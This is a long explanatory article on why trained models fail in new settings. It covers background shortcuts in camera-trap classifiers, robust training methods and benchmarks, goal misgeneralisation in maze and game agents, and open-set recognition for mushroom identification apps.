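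Background is only part of the explanation. Cropping roughly halved the errors at both kinds of site, but the network still made 2.4 times as many errors at new sites. The crops still contained some ground around the animal, and the sites also differed in lighting, camera type and camera angle. In one case, the network classified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with 84% confidence. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva removed every shortcut they could think of from a dataset, and their classifiers still did worse in new settings.

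More pictures from the same sites hardly helped. In other runs on cropped pictures, accuracy at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all. Going from two training sites to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected the gap between familiar and new sites to narrow with many more than ten. They estimated that a network needs 20 times as many examples of an animal to be as accurate at new sites as at familiar ones. That figure is rough, because the lines they fitted to the data explain only about a quarter of the variation.

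Detecting animals transferred to new sites better than identifying their species. A detector that drew boxes around animals had a mean average precision of about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones. This rose to about 85% at both when the researchers used only the picture from each burst in which the detector was most confident.

These measurements are better evidence than two popular stories about the same problem. The first probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects its many versions. In it, an army trained a network to find tanks and later discovered that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The second is about a real classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them, but its makers had trained it badly on purpose to test whether people would notice.

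### Why the lowest average error favours the background

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the function f with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

min over f of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels in 2,000 pictures. The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, gives the right answer 95% of the time. The animal's shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, because it is sometimes blurred or partly hidden.

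| Training pictures | Number | Right by background | Right by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Camel on sand | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,800 (90%) |

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is 0.05 for the background rule and 0.10 for the shape rule. Training therefore favours the background rule, even though that rule is wrong about every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

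A network that uses both cues does no better than one that uses only the background. Of the training pictures that show a camel-like shape on grass, 95 are cows whose shape is misleading and 45 are camels, so "cow" is right 68% of the time. For a cow-like shape on sand, "camel" is right 68% of the time. The network therefore does best by following the background whenever the cues disagree. This differs from underspecification, in which a sound rule would have scored just as well in training.

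The network is then used in a place where most cows graze on dunes and most camels live in green fields. Out of 2,000 pictures from there, the background rule gets 200 right (10%), while the shape rule still gets 1,800 right (90%).

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group has the highest:

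min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers, and E_g is an average over the training examples in group g. If the groups are the four combinations of animal and background above, the background rule is wrong on 100% of its worst group and the shape rule is wrong on 10% of its worst group, so the shape rule does better under group DRO.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tests reliance on the background with a dataset called Waterbirds, made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

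| Training settings | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Training stopped early | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, both methods got every training picture right. The network was large enough to memorise the 56 exceptions, which brought the worst group's training loss close to zero and left group DRO with almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement in this situation. That was true on their celebrity face dataset, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group, but on Waterbirds group DRO was still 17 points ahead.

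The weight penalty and early stopping both prevented the network from memorising everything. Ordinary training then sacrificed accuracy on the rare pictures to keep its average high, as in the invented example, while group DRO did not. Even so, with the weight penalty, accuracy on the smallest group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. The researchers propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a setting, so that training gives small groups more weight.

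Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, so someone must already have noticed the shortcut and recorded which pictures contain it. The finished network does not need these labels. The formula also protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups, not against changes within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of the Waterbirds dataset, and most of the existing methods it compared became notably less accurate on their worst group.

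### Looking for a rule that fits every environment

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, does not need labels for the background, but it does need to know which environment each training picture came from. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, it learns features for which the best linear classifier is the same in every training environment. This can be written as

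min over φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w∘φ) for every environment e

The function φ turns a picture into features, w turns the features into an answer, and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e.

Suppose that half the cow and camel pictures come from a hill farm, where the background matches the animal 98% of the time, and half from a valley farm, where it matches 92% of the time. The average is still 95%. Networks usually train with a loss that depends on the probability they assign to each answer. For an animal on grass, the best probability of "cow" is 98% at the hill farm and 92% at the valley farm, so no classifier based on the background is best at both. For an animal shaped like a cow, the best probability is 90% at both farms. IRM therefore uses shape rather than the background, even though shape gives a higher average error.

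If the background matched the animal 95% of the time at both farms, it would also pass the test, and IRM would favour it because it gives a lower loss. The method works only if the shortcut's strength differs enough between the training environments to show up in a limited number of pictures.

Even on simple problems, the gain can be small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used handwritten digits whose colour gave a misleading hint. With 500 training images, ordinary training got 69.0% right in the new setting, IRM got 72.0%, and a network given grey images got 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reported a test in which the link between the cue and the answer reversed. Ordinary training scored 21.1%, group DRO 21.2% and IRM 21.5%, while the paper's own method scored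 59.9%.

### New backgrounds and larger collections

Engineers can also weaken the shortcut in the data and leave the training method alone. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses software to find the main object in each training picture and cut around it. An image generator then paints four new backgrounds. If there are two equally common backgrounds, the new ones are unrelated to the object, and each original gets k copies, the share of pictures in which background and object match falls from a to

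a′ = (a + k/2) / (k + 1)

With a = 0.95 and four copies, a′ is 0.59. Shape is still right 90% of the time, so relying on shape now gives the lowest average error, and ordinary training pushes the model towards it.

This method needs no environment labels, but engineers have to know that they should change the background. It would not remove a shortcut based on camera angle or infrared light. The robots trained on randomised plain floors had a similar problem on patterned ones.

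Pretraining on a large, varied collection requires the least knowledge of the training environments. Developers hope the collection already shows each animal in many places and from many angles. Pretraining fails if the larger collection has the same bias, which is likely for cows and grass. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that MSCOCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, often shows objects in their characteristic surroundings. The camera-trap classifier of Beery and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but its errors still doubled at new sites.

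Zero-shot transfer is unnecessary if people can label some pictures from the new place. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) had found that accuracy could collapse in a new region, where both the species and the backgrounds may be unfamiliar. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, they used a general animal detector and trained a classifier on a small set of labelled local pictures.

### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

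Domain generalisation is the study of how to train models in several environments so that they work in another from which no data is available. By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for this, but had tested them with different networks and different amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed for comparing the methods on equal terms. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and ran the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

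They also varied how they chose among those 20 combinations. One way used held-out pictures from the training environments. Another, which they call an oracle, used labelled pictures from the test environment, which would not be available in real zero-shot transfer. The table gives the accuracy of four methods on coloured digits and on Terra Incognita, their name for a set of Beery's camera sites. MMD makes the features of different environments statistically similar.

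| Method | Camera sites, chosen on training data | Camera sites, chosen on test data | Coloured digits, chosen on training data | Coloured digits, chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 52.7% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 47.9% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 53.1% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| MMD | 49.3% | 52.7% | 51.8% | 63.4% |

Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same in the published version of the study, which compares fourteen methods instead of nine. They suspect that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network, randomly distorted the training pictures and tuned the settings carefully. But at the camera sites, ordinary training got fewer than half the pictures right. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022)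 later reported 46.1% for ordinary training, 47.6% for IRM and 43.2% for group DRO.

Group DRO was given much less information here than on Waterbirds. Its groups were camera sites, not combinations of animal and background, so it could give more weight to a difficult site but could not directly pick out animals in unusual surroundings. This is probably part of the reason it improved results greatly on Waterbirds but not at the camera sites.

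On the coloured digits, the result depended heavily on how the researchers chose the settings. IRM was almost 12 points ahead of ordinary training when they used test data to choose, but slightly behind when they used training data. This is probably because the held-out training pictures contained the same colour shortcut, so versions of the network that relied on colour scored well on them. Someone deploying a system somewhere new would have only the training data to choose with.

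Several papers responded to DomainBed in different ways. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that specialised methods fail because they add a penalty to the training loss, and lowering this penalty can increase the network's ordinary errors everywhere. It proposes lowering the penalty only to the extent that the ordinary loss does not rise. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, object that a single accuracy figure does not show why a method failed, and they divide the error into components. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, investigated why ordinary training does well and found that a leading theory of transfer does not explain it closely.

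Other replies concern the test itself. Zhang (2023), in *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization*, argues that datasets with only four or six environments contain too little variety to learn from. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, identifies two ways information about the test data may leak into the standard procedure. According to *Spawrious* (2023), most of the DomainBed datasets don't deliberately tie a background to an answer and then reverse the link. Waterbirds has such a link, but its test pictures don't come from a new environment.

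Specialised training methods can help when the shortcut is extreme. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to medical data and then reversed them. With the strongest shortcuts, ordinary training did worse than chance. The specialised methods did better, but still much worse than a model trained without the shortcut.

### Accuracy on the line

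If ordinary training does as well as anything else, engineers might simply make a classifier as accurate as possible on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give evidence for this approach. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets, the points fell close to a line:

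Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The numbers a and b depend on the pair of datasets. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model that is right 84% of the time on familiar data is right about 76% of the time on new data, and one at 98% falls to about 92%, so the models' ranking stays the same.

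The study included wildlife pictures from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. As in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, the test pictures came from camera traps that were not in the training data. The line explained 88% of the variation in transformed accuracy at new cameras for models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% for models trained from scratch. Dividing the same pictures differently into training and test sets gave a weaker relationship.

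Pretrained models were more accurate at both the old and new cameras, and the line relating their two accuracies differed from that of the other models. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints may have helped, since each camera trap has only one. On satellite pictures, which are all taken from directly above, pretraining also raised accuracy, but the pretrained models stayed on the same line as the others.

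Some datasets showed no clear linear relationship between accuracy in familiar and new settings. On tissue slides from different hospitals, models that were right 95% of the time at familiar hospitals were right anywhere from about 50% of the time, which is chance, to 95% at a new one.

Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple mathematical model, provided that the direction of the shift is random and unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A reversed shortcut breaks that condition, because the data change in precisely the feature the classifier relies on. In the cow and camel example, suppose a classifier follows the background on a randomly chosen share s of pictures and shape on the rest:

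Accuracy in training = 0.90 + 0.05s

Accuracy in the new place = 0.90 − 0.80s

For each point of accuracy a recogniser gains in training by using the background, it loses 16 points in the new place. But if the background were still right 92% of the time there, accuracy in the new place would be 0.90 + 0.02s. Relying on the background would then help in both places, and would raise scores on a benchmark built from pictures of the new place.

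*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the leading benchmarks have this flaw. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen and colleagues, states that a benchmark is a useful test only if the shortcut reverses, or becomes sufficiently unreliable, in the new setting. They prove that benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive relationship between the two accuracies. Since most popular benchmarks do show one, they conclude that these benchmarks can't measure the benefit of removing shortcuts. On this view, DomainBed's result is weak evidence of how the specialised methods would perform if a shortcut reversed.

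A strong overall correlation between accuracy at old and new sites can also hide a set of pictures on which the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 2,980 models on three of the Terra Incognita sites and tested them on a fourth. The correlation between accuracy at the old sites and at the new one was 0.89. They then searched the 6,122 pictures from the new site for a subset that would make this correlation as negative as possible. On the 1,000 pictures selected, it was −0.77, so models that did better at the old sites tended to do worse. These pictures included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The pictures left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats in daylight and in the centre of the frame.

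The researchers searched for pictures that would give this result, so it could have been an accident of selection. To guard against that, they used some models to choose the pictures and others to measure the correlation. The result held, even when the two sets of models had different architectures. Randomly chosen pictures still gave a positive correlation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong gave one near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

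This is good evidence that the overall figure hides a group of pictures on which higher accuracy at the old sites goes with lower accuracy at the new ones. It is weaker evidence that a background shortcut is responsible. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can also make the two accuracies move in opposite directions.

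A reasonable defence of the existing benchmarks is that they may represent ordinary use. If cows usually stand on grass in the new place too, a classifier that relies on grass will have high average accuracy there. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the exceptions matter. A count of common animals may still be useful despite some errors on unusual pictures, but a search for a rare animal outside its usual habitat would not be.

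### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models are trained on images from far more places than a classifier trained on ten camera sites. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that researchers tend to assume ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use, but that this assumption is wrong in some critical situations.

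*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) tested systems built from large pretrained models, including DINOv2 and ChatGPT, on camera-trap pictures from New Zealand, California and Central Europe. Without training on the camera sites, these systems performed about as well as the best supervised approach, both at locations that approach had been trained on and at new ones.

Salaudeen and Zhang's team also tested vision-language models on the Terra Incognita pictures, on which the ranking of ordinary classifiers had reversed. The ranking of these models did not reverse, and the correlation was 0.84. The team warns against treating this as proof of robustness. If the models had never seen pictures from any of the sites, there was no familiar setting to compare with the test site. If they had seen these public datasets in training, none of the pictures were new to them.

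Another approach is to test for shortcuts directly. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a benchmark for vision-language models that covers misleading cues, such as backgrounds, accompanying objects and textures, found outside artificial datasets like Waterbirds. If a model's accuracy drops significantly when such a cue is present, the model probably relies on it. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing which places the model saw in training.

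Research on newer models still addresses the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning*, from August 2026, connects background shortcuts to hallucination, in which a model reports an object that is not in the picture. For example, if boats usually appear with water in the training pictures, a model may report a boat in a picture of an empty lake. Beery's example was the opposite, because the cow was in the picture but the service's labels described only the beach.

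## Game agents that meet an unfamiliar object

A recogniser missed the cow on the beach, a familiar animal, because of its surroundings. Game agents can miss a familiar object because its colour has changed. In one experiment, an agent's score in a survival game fell by almost half when trees, cows and enemies changed colour. Agents can also treat a new object as the prize they were trained to reach. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

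In the survival game, agents recovered much of their lost performance after a little experience with the new colours. More practice with yellow lines would not have taught an agent whether to choose the gem or the red line, because nothing in training showed which feature of the yellow line mattered.

### A yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. The line's position was also random, so the agent could not learn to head for a particular corner. They then tested the agent in mazes with no yellow line, but with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in random places. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, with a sampling error of about 6 percentage points either way. These trials exclude mazes in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

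Neither choice is wrong by the training data:

| Object | Yellow? | A line? | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Yellow gem | Yes | No | Never appeared |
| Red line | No | Yes | Never appeared |

"Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" earned the same reward in every training maze, a nearly pure case of underspecification. Langosco and colleagues call the agent's pursuit of yellow things goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines. If the designer wanted yellow things, the agent behaved as intended.

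### How a green-channel detector picks the gem

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a weakness in this experiment. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, shrinking erased the red line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Sometimes when the agent went to the gem, the line may have been missing from its input.

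The researchers built a simpler version of the game with small mazes, no dead ends, and objects that stayed visible and had pure colours. A training run took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Touching either object ended the episode. A competent agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

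The first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem.

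The way a computer stores colour explains much of this. The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue in each pixel from 0 to 255. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue. On a black background, the objects have these values:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
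| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can find the yellow line in training by responding only to high values in the green channel. In the test, the gem has a green value of 255, while the red line has 0, the same as the background. The agent goes to the gem because that is the only object it detects.

The red line and the gem both have a red value of 255, so an agent that uses the red channel detects both and must choose between them some other way. If the line is green instead, the red-channel agent detects only the gem, while an agent that uses the green channel detects both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that preferred the green line had learned to use the green channel. That cannot be the full explanation, because the gem is just as bright in that channel. But the green line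 looks exactly like the yellow line there and the gem does not, so these agents may have used shape to choose between them.

The agents' apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore partly a preference for one colour channel. The training data did not determine which channel an agent would prefer, and the random seed helped determine it. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

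If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They tended to do so, but one preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the other. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which no single-channel rule would produce. Another 100 agents were trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

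Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### When shape counts for more than colour

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, then trained some of them on a second object. They tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training, and ran 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices followed the shape of the training object more than its colour.

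Image resolution may account for part of the difference. Brown and Young's agents saw maze squares up to 16 pixels wide, while in the largest mazes of the original experiment the squares were only two or three pixels wide, too few to show much of a shape. But squares in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes were about 13 pixels wide, and most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. Brown and Young also used different shapes, with crosses, rings, diamonds and plus signs instead of lines and gems.

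The agents' choices among unfamiliar objects were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(score of A − score of B)])

An object that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Brown and Young also modelled how training produces these scores. In a simplified form of their model, training on one object gives a new object a share of its value:

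share = (total weight of the features they have in common) / (total weight of the training object's features)

A feature's weight reflects how readily the network learns to value it. Suppose shape has a weight of 4 and colour a weight of 1. After the agent trains on a red cross, a blue cross has 4/5 of the red cross's value, and a red ring has 1/5. With the weights reversed, the agent would prefer the red ring, much as Langosco's agent preferred the gem.

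Agents that trained on one object and then another kept some of their preference for features of the first, even when the second object lacked them. Each training sequence used only one random seed, so the pattern across 108 agents is more reliable than any single agent's preferences, which might change on retraining.

### Recoloured trees, cows and enemies

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which an agent collects wood and stone, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) created variants of Crafter, called CrafterOOD, in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*. In some variants, the things an agent encounters most often, such as trees, cows, stones, zombies and skeletons, each come in four differently coloured versions. In the hardest test, agents trained with only the first version of each and then played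 with the other three.

Recolouring the objects is a covariate shift, because a tree still provides wood and a zombie still attacks. In the maze, by contrast, the designer had never decided whether the gem or the red line was the right answer.

The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent managed achievement i, the score is

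S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)]

The logarithm gives a lot of weight to rare successes. Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% improves the score as much as raising it from 49.5% to 100%.

The table compares two agents. LSTM-CNN combines an image network with a memory of earlier moments. The object-centred agent divides the image into a grid of patches, records where each patch is, and learns how much attention to give each one. Stanić and colleagues hoped this would help it learn about objects separately from the scenes around them.

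| Share of each new version in training | LSTM-CNN, training | LSTM-CNN, new versions | Object-centred, training | Object-centred, new versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.7 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 11.9 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 2% | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| 4% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 8% | 10.7 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

With no exposure to the new versions, LSTM-CNN lost 4.9 points. With 2% exposure to each version (6% in total), it lost less than half as much, and with 8% each it lost almost nothing. For the object-centred agent, 1% exposure to each version reduced the drop from 3.1 points to 1.0. Scores varied by about a point between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

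The object-centred agent looks better against LSTM-CNN than against two agents with neither memory nor patches, which scored 7.3 and 7.7 on versions with unseen colours, not far below its 8.0. The agent that scored 7.3 used the same image network as LSTM-CNN, so adding memory lowered the score on unseen colours from 7.3 to 5.8, although it made almost no difference on familiar ones.

These results show that agents can fail to recognise familiar objects whose appearance has changed. Stanić and colleagues write that an agent trained on one version relies on pure chance or on things that still look the same, such as water. The results do not show whether agents also mistake one object for another, such as a recoloured zombie for a cow, because the score counts achievements and not approaches to the wrong object.

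Exposure works in Crafter because the game already rewards an agent for eating a cow of any colour. It could also work in the maze if some training mazes contained yellow gems and red lines, but the designer would first have to decide which should earn the reward.

### Acting when several rewards fit

An agent could also take into account that its training leaves the goal ambiguous. *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an agent trained to reach a red door, the only red object in its mazes. It then enters a maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. Its training fits a reward for red doors, for doors of any colour, or for red objects of any kind. Armstrong proposes that the agent visit both the blue door and the red window, in an order that depends on the layout and on how likely each reward is.

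Visiting both objects satisfies every likely reward but makes the route longer. Suppose the maze agent gives a 70% chance to "yellow things are rewarded" and a 30% chance to "lines are rewarded", and reaching the right object earns 10 points. Going only to the yellow gem earns 7 points on average. Visiting both objects earns 10 points minus a penalty for the detour, so it is better if the penalty is less than 3. If the penalty is 2, the agent should be willing to give up as many as 2 points for an answer that makes the detour unnecessary. Armstrong also recommends giving up some reward to ask when that is possible.

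Visiting both objects is a bad plan if the wrong one does harm. With a penalty of 20 for touching the wrong object, the agent would lose 12 every time. Going only to the gem would still be worth 1 on average, and an answer would be worth up to 9. In the mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, visiting both would be impossible because the episode ended when the agent touched an object.

An agent cannot satisfy some rewards one after another. Training episodes ended at the red door, so the agent also cannot tell whether the reward was for reaching the door or for staying beside it. If it was for staying, the agent has to choose between the door and the window without knowing which is right. Alternating between them makes sense only if each further moment in one place is worth less than the one before. The method also requires the intended reward to be among the candidates, to be given a reasonable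 probability, and to be on a scale comparable to that of the other candidates.

A more cautious approach assumes the worst about anything new. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants. Any other reward that would have produced the same behaviour in training remains a candidate. Their robot then chooses the route ξ with the best worst case:

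max over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) counts what the robot meets along the route, such as squares of grass, and w is a candidate set of values for those things. In one test, the designer had planned for grass, dirt and a target, but the new map also contained lava. Training had not determined the value of lava, so it might be +10 or −10. The robot planned its route as if the value were −10 and went around the lava.

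Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same reasoning would make the robot avoid good things too, such as "a giant pot of gold". In another test, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised, but Langosco's test mazes had no object that matched the target in both colour and shape.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that their method would probably fail if it described terrain by red, green and blue values, because it is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of the features. In the maze example, yellow is red plus green, so if red things and green things are each worth 0, yellow things must be worth 0 too. The method's candidates therefore can't include a rule that rewards only yellow things.

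In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested hedging in a platform game where the coin had always been at the right-hand end during training. Their algorithm explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent that hedged by maximising their average got the coin in 65.4% of levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent. When a person picked the right candidate from two pictures, the figure rose to 71.7%.

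One answer from a person was therefore worth about twice as much as hedging. The method needs data from the new levels, so it is not strictly zero-shot transfer, and the algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies agents in the same game that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. These agents have to detect that something is unfamiliar, but one that relies on the green channel may detect little that is new in a yellow gem.

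### Agents built on vision-language models

Agents built on large pretrained models have seen far more kinds of object than a maze agent has, but in recent tests they have both missed objects and falsely recognised them. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), models wrote programs to play games. Many wrote their own code for finding objects and guessed which colour ranges to look for. One program required yellow to have a saturation of at least 100, so it would miss a paler yellow coin with a saturation of 80. Wrong guesses left some programs unable to detect anything, even in games with high-contrast graphics.

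Some programs also read the colour channels in the wrong order. If a program reads red-green-blue data as blue-green-red, yellow (255, 255, 0) becomes full blue and full green, which is cyan.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) used a vision-language model to rate recorded moments of play, so that a learning agent could practise on the more useful ones. The researchers then redrew keys as lava and doors as boxes, or covered every object with abstract patterns, but only in the pictures the model received. The agent learned fastest when the model received the ordinary pictures. The model's ratings evidently depended on keys and doors looking as they usually do.

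In robot control, the learned rule can be tied to a whole scene instead of a colour or shape. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested models that turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a model still reached to where the bottle usually stood and tried to grasp it. It also made nearly the same movements when random letters replaced the instruction. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the models still reached for the original one in nearly all runs.

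Familiar games can similarly mislead language models. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tests for this by giving vision-language models both standard and inverted game rules, to separate errors of interpretation from errors of perception. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts at new games that came without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 0.18%. Both often mistook an unfamiliar game for a known one, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

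In a game about key combinations, GPT-5.5 reasoned that it might be playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It wrote that "the central object might be the ball", according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. This is false recognition, as with the yellow gem, but here the game had a definite right answer.

A newer model has largely overcome the problem on this benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels in the second setup at its maximum reasoning setting. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a player can test a guess by acting on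 it. Langosco's agent, by contrast, could not learn from its choice in the test mazes, and its training had not shown which choice was correct.

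## Mushroom identifiers that must decide what is edible

A game player can test a guess about an unfamiliar object by making a move, but eating a mushroom is a dangerous way to find out whether it is edible. *Amanita mushroom poisonings prompt concerns after deaths* (Hetter, 2026) reports 39 mushroom poisonings in Northern California between November and March. Four people died and three needed liver transplants. Most of those poisoned had eaten wild mushrooms. The article does not link the outbreak to apps.

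Phone apps and chat models now name mushrooms from photographs, and some people rely on those names when they decide what to eat. An identifier can confuse two species from its training data, or it can mistake a species missing from that data for one it was trained on. Avoiding the second error requires open-set recognition, in which a classifier must also detect inputs that belong to none of its known classes. The methods researchers have tested on mushroom photographs do this poorly.

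### Why a new species gets a familiar name

A typical classifier computes a score zₖ, called a logit, for each species k in its training data. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier's probabilities cover only the species it knows, and they always add up to 100%. Suppose it knows three species and gives a photograph of a fourth the scores 2, 0 and 0. Those scores convert to a probability of 79% for the first species and about 11% for each of the others. No probability is left for "none of these", so the app displays the name of the first species.

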